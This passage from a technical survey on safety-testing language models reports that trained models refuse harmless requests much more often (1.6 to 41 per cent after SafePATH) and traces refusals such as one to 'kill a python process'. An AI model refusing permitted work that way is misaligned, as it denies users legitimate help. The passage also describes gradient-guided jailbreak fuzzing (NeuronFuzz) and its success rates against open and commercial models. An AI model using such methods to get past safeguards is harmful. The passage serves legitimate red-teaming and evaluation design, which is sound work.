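| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 97% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4% | 49% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0% | 48% | 96% |

The advantage is largest on the two models that resisted the original templates best. For each success, LLM-Fuzzer needed 180 to 304 complete answers from the model, while NeuronFuzz needed one, for the final check, and took roughly half the time.

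In an ablation on GPT-OSS-20B, the fuzzer succeeded on 4 per cent of questions when it used pass-or-fail feedback and chose which words to change at random. Replacing the pass-or-fail verdicts with the alarm score, which ranks the candidates, raised this to 21 per cent. Using the score to choose the words as well raised it to 99 per cent, so most of the gain came from this second change. LLM-Fuzzer, which also uses pass-or-fail feedback, reached 48 per cent on the same model with operators that rewrite whole templates, so the 4 per cent doesn't show that such feedback is useless.

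NeuronFuzz needs the model's weights, so an outside tester can't run it directly on a commercial model. Xu and colleagues instead optimised templates on two open models and tested them on others. The best single template succeeded on an average of 70 per cent of questions across eight other open models and 44 per cent across six models accessed through commercial interfaces. Among those six, the rate ranged from 17 per cent for Grok 4.5 to 85 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The templates also worked on five models that accept images, bringing the total to 21 models.

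These success rates also depend on judges. Two safety classifiers labelled every answer, and people reviewed only the answers where the classifiers disagreed. Errors that both classifiers made would have gone unnoticed.

The alarm score also replaces only part of what code coverage does. Coverage guides the search and shows how much of a program remains untested. A low alarm score shows that a prompt is closer to one kind of failure, but not which other behaviour the tests have missed. LEST's count of 17 out of 29 testable claims is more like a coverage figure because it shows which claims the benchmark doesn't test. But a claim counts as covered once a single request matches it, even if the tester has tried only one way of wording that request.

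## A test design that varies structure and length together

No published study seems to have crossed grammar-generated prompts with controlled changes in input length. Fu and colleagues came closest by combining four structures with three lengths, but they defined the structures by hand and did not vary parts such as the role or the format instruction.

The design below is a proposal rather than established practice, and it combines methods from separate studies. The example is the harmless cookery service, whose system message requires the assistant to answer in French.

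### The property and the variants

A tester first writes down what the system should do, in a form an oracle can check. For the cookery service, this could be "The assistant answers every recipe question in French, whatever the role, format, padding, position or length." A safety test would instead use two lists of requests, one the model should decline and one it should answer. Inputs over the limit need a separate property requiring the system to either return an error or keep the system message intact.

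The requests also have to suit the application. In *Does Fuzzing LLMs Actually Work?*, Sauter argues that fixed lists of attacks rarely work on language model applications. A hotel-booking assistant that rejects anything unrelated to travel may refuse a whole list of generic attacks because they are off topic. Sauter works for Promptfoo, whose tool generates tailored tests, and the article reports no measurements. Still, the example shows that a high refusal rate can have little to do with safety.

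The 20 cookery prompts that cover every pair of parts can serve as the variants. The tester uses the same 20 at every length, so that each prompt can be compared with itself across lengths. *MINE* (2026), a study of defences against prompt injection, used this kind of pairing when it tested each defence on 694 short samples and on longer versions of the same samples, which averaged 4,032 words.

*Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) argues against padding because the added text may itself change a model's behaviour, and it uses texts at their natural lengths instead. However, its short texts came from one reading test and its long ones from another, so a fall in accuracy could mean that the second test was harder. Padding is artificial, but it lets researchers ask the same question at different lengths.

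### Counting tokens and choosing lengths

Suppose the window holds 128,000 tokens. The tester reserves 8,000 for the answer and 2,000 for text that never changes, such as the system message, role markers and delimiters:

```
128,000 − 8,000 − 2,000 = 118,000
```

The remaining 118,000 tokens are for the prompt variant and its padding. At a test length of 1,000 tokens, a 30-token variant gets 970 tokens of padding and a 20-token variant gets 980, so inputs with different structures have the same length.

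The tester should count tokens in the finished input, because tokens can merge where two pieces of text meet, and should use the target model's own tokenizer. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* counted tokens for a Qwen model with tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer. If two tokenizers differ by 2 per cent, the error at 118,000 tokens is 2,360 tokens, which is too large for a boundary test. With a commercial service, the tester should also check the count that the service reports, since the service may add its own text.

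Reserving eight thousand tokens for the answer may not be enough. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reserves 8,192 for reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. *LatentMD* (2026), a study of formatting errors, allowed 7,168, which cut off about 12 to 13 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers but none from GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

The example uses eight lengths:

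| Length in tokens | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | Baseline |
| 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 | Comparison with other models at the same absolute length |
| 106,200 | 90 per cent of the available space |
| 117,999, 118,000 and 118,001 | Boundary test |

A context of 64,000 tokens fills 54 per cent of the space here, but only about 6 per cent in a model with a million-token window. If both models begin to fail at 64,000 tokens, absolute length is the more likely cause. If each begins to fail at 90 per cent of its own space, the cause is more likely to be how full the window is.

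The software may also truncate prompts well below the advertised limit. One developer reported a cut at about 75,000 tokens. A binary search can find the real limit. The tester tries the midpoint between a length that arrives intact and one that doesn't, then repeats with the half that contains the limit. If 64,000 tokens arrive intact and 118,001 don't, 16 calls are enough to find the exact limit, as long as it stays fixed.

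### Padding, position and harmless tasks

The main run uses one type of padding, unrelated prose, placed either before or after the prompt. A second type can follow on a smaller set of prompts. The padding itself must be harmless. Chen and colleagues screened their Wikipedia filler with several safety classifiers and dropped any passage that even one of them flagged. For tests at more than two positions, they calculated the amount of text before the passage as

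```
padding before = (L − v) × p
```

rounded down, where L is the total length, v the length of the passage and p its position from 0 to 1. They measured in words, but the same formula works for tokens.

The tester can run each variant ten times with a different sample of padding each time, using the same ten samples for every variant. This makes an odd feature of one sample less likely to affect the result and keeps comparisons between variants fair. The tester should also run one condition twice with identical inputs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this a null test, because the true difference is zero. Any difference that appears is noise, so a difference of similar size between two context lengths would be little evidence that length has an effect.

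A safety test also needs to pair every harmful request with a harmless one that has the same structure, padding and position, to measure any loss of ability. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models with 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of context and found a median drop in accuracy of 10.4 percentage points.

Harmless requests also show whether a model has become too cautious. Fu and colleagues tested a small reasoning model before and after SafePATH, a type of safety training. The share of safe answers to their split requests rose from 34 to 82 per cent, but refusals of harmless requests in a separate test rose from 1.6 to 41 per cent.

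### Recording errors and cut answers

For each call, the tester should record the model version, date and settings, the number of tokens sent and the number the service reports, any error message, and the code for why the answer ended. If the software summarizes the conversation history to shorten it, the tester should record the summary too.

Without these records, a study can test a model on text that lacks the answer. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) examined security research that uses language models to look for faults in program code. Of 15 such studies, eight used at least one model with a context window of 512 tokens or fewer. In one known case, the faulty line came after the first 512 tokens, so a model with a 512-token window could not have found it.

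*LatentMD* excluded responses that reached the length limit. Doing this in a safety test could inflate the refusal rate, because refusals are usually short and most of the excluded responses would not be refusals. If a model refuses 50 requests and answers 50, and the limit cuts off 12 of the answers, excluding those 12 raises the refusal rate from 50 to 57 per cent.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) instead estimates how much truncated answers affect a score:

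```
shift = share of answers cut off × (pass rate of cut answers − pass rate of the rest)
```

If the limit cuts off 12 per cent of answers, and 40 per cent of those pass, compared with 90 per cent of the rest, the shift is −6 points. The study flags any result with a shift of at least 4 points in either direction. A comparison between lengths requires the shift at each length, because the share of truncated answers may change with length.

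### Cost and ways to reduce it

With 20 variants, two positions, ten repeats and eight lengths, the number of calls is

```
20 × 2 × 10 × 8 = 3,200
```

The eight lengths add up to 565,200 tokens. Each occurs in 400 calls, so the run uses about 226 million input tokens, plus 6.4 million for the fixed text. At an assumed price of $2 per million, the input would cost about $465. Adding harmless partners would double the cost, and adding a second type of padding would double it again.

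These are three cheaper plans:

| Plan | Calls | Input tokens, without the fixed text |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 3,200 | 226 million |
| Only 12 calls at each boundary length | 2,036 | 89 million |
| Only 1,000 and 106,200 tokens at first | 800 | 43 million |
| Pairwise coverage that includes length and position | 400 | 28 million |

The safest way to save tokens is to cut calls at the three boundary lengths. These calls use 63 per cent of the tokens but mainly test the software, which should treat all 20 variants alike. Starting with only two lengths is riskier because behaviour doesn't always change steadily with length. In padding tests by Hadeliya and colleagues, for example, GPT-4.1-nano's refusals rose and then fell again, so testing only the two extremes could have missed most of the rise.

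The pairwise plan treats length and position as two more parts of the prompt. Eight lengths and five requests make 40 pairs, so the plan needs at least 40 inputs. A suitable set of 40 also covers every other pair, while the full design has 320 inputs. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that such plans assume most failures involve only a few factors. The plan could therefore miss a failure that needs a certain role, a certain format and a long input. The tester also can't directly compare one prompt at several lengths, so this plan is better for finding failures than for measuring the effect of length.

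*M³-Test* compares smaller test sets with a complete one to see which failures they miss. A tester could do the same on a cheap model before relying on the pairwise plan for an expensive one.

Many services charge less for input that begins with text they have recently processed, so placing the same padding before each variant reduces the cost of testing. The discount saves less when the variant comes first, because the inputs then differ from the start.

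### What zero failures can show

Suppose that a tester runs 300 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. The highest rate that would still give it at least a 5 per cent chance is

```
1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%
```

If 300 trials produce no failures, a tester can rule out failure rates above about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. For large numbers of trials, this upper limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of trials. Ruling out rates above 0.1 per cent therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

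The trials have to be independent draws from the prompts that the claim is about. Repeating one prompt 300 times puts a limit on the failure rate for that prompt and shows little about the next one. In the cookery design, the same five requests occur in all 3,200 calls. If no call failed, the limit would depend on what the tester treated as a separate trial:

| Separate trial | Number | Highest failure rate consistent with no failures |
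|---|---|---|
| Each call | 3,200 | 0.09% |
| Each prompt | 20 | 14% |
| Each request | 5 | 45% |

The correct figure is probably between the first and the last. The first would be right only if calls with the same request were no more alike than calls with different requests, and the last would be right if all calls with the same request had the same outcome.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole requests to estimate how much the result depends on which requests were chosen. The tester draws requests at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each one, and repeats this thousands of times. With only five requests, the estimate would be very rough.

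Treating repeated answers to the same prompt as independent can greatly understate the uncertainty. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a Python library for these calculations, cites evidence that standard errors can more than triple once they account for the repetition. With ten repeats per prompt, the factor can reach √10, about 3.2, if the ten answers to each prompt agree.

It is therefore better to use the same number of calls to test more requests. With 25 requests, pairwise coverage takes 100 prompts, and running each prompt twice at every length and position again takes 3,200 calls. If none failed, the limit based on requests would fall from 45 to 11 per cent.

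Two calls per prompt are too few to measure any one prompt's failure rate. A failure that happens 20 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of not appearing in two calls. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found failures with fixed prompts even when the model's sampling was made less random, and warns that running each prompt only a few times can misstate the risk. The tester can add calls for prompts that gave mixed results, as long as these extra calls don't count towards the overall failure rate.

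Published results of zero need the same care. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared developers' reports of zero or near-zero results. One report covered repeated attempts at a single task, while another counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. These numbers can't be treated as counts of independent trials. A rate reported as 0 per cent without a count could even be one failure in 300, rounded down.

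People should read every apparent failure and a random sample of the passes before calculating any rate, because reviewers in the study by Moshood and colleagues confirmed only 19 of the 312 failures that classifiers flagged. Reviewers should not know the input's length, because it could influence their verdicts.

### Shrinking a failure

A failing input of 106,200 tokens is hard to interpret. Delta debugging shrinks it by removing parts and checking whether the failure remains. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) credits the standard algorithm, ddmin, to Zeller and Hildebrandt. It credits a later version, which follows the input's grammar, to Misherghi and Su.

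Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DDOR*, applied ddmin to refusals of harmless requests:

1. Split the prompt into two blocks.
2. Remove one block at a time and send the rest to the model.
3. If the model still refuses, keep the shorter prompt, reduce the number of blocks by one (but never below two) and return to step 2.
4. If no removal preserves the refusal, double the number of blocks and return to step 2.
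5. Stop when each block is a single unit and none can be removed.

The algorithm removed whole sentences first and split the prompt into words only when one sentence was left. In one example, a model refused to explain how to "kill a python process", and the algorithm reduced the prompt to the word "kill". The model answered after "kill" was replaced with "terminate". Across two public sets of harmless requests, rewriting only the fragment the algorithm found reduced refusals by an average of 69 per cent.

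The result is 1-minimal, which means removing any single unit ends the failure. A shorter failing prompt may still exist. Zhou and colleagues also point out that a fragment can cause a refusal for a different reason from the full prompt. If the failure is a harmful answer, the tester should keep the request fixed and shrink only the text around it, so the request stays harmful.

Deleting text also shortens the input, so structure and length change together again. To avoid this, the tester can replace each deleted part with the same number of padding tokens, and shorten the padding only after finding the parts that matter. Suppose the cookery assistant answers this prompt in English when 106,000 tokens of padding follow it: "You are a cookery teacher. I have only one pan. How do I make onion soup? Answer as a table."

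- With the role and context replaced by padding, it still answers in English.
- With the format instruction replaced as well, it answers in French.
- With the format instruction restored and the total length halved to 53,100 tokens, it answers in English.
- At 26,550 tokens, it answers in French.

The failure therefore needs the table instruction and a length somewhere between 26,550 and 53,100 tokens. More tests could narrow this range further.

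One call per test is enough only if the failure happens every time. If it happens 20 per cent of the time, a single call will wrongly reject a correct reduction four times out of five. With 20 calls per test, the failure would almost certainly appear at least once, and the four tests above would take 80 calls and about 6 million input tokens.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) studies the same problem in simulations of a lift system and a mobile robot. The baseline method runs every candidate repeatedly and compares the results statistically, and the faster versions do the full check only when necessary. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because they left out events that added randomness. Nobody seems to have checked whether this also holds for long prompts. The search selects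 the final version partly because it happened to fail, so the tester should run it again with new calls.

### Open-source tools

Several open-source tools can run parts of this design:

| Tool | Approach | Possible use here |
|---|---|---|
| garak | Sends prepared probes and checks the answers with detectors | A first scan for known weaknesses |
| PyRIT, from Microsoft | Rewrites prompts with converters and rates answers with scorers | Mutating and scoring prompts |
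| promptfoo | Generates tests from a description of the application | Finding requests that suit the application |
| Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute | Runs a set of inputs through a model and scores the answers | Running and repeating the finished inputs |

Inspect seems the closest fit, because the tester can build each input separately and load the whole set. With any of the four, the tester would probably have to write code for the prompt grammar and for padding to an exact token count. *evalci* can then calculate standard errors that account for repeated answers.

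A tool can also interfere with a boundary test by adding its own instructions, shortening a long input or retrying after an error. Sending one harmless 118,001-token input both through the tool and directly to the model would reveal most of these changes before the full run.
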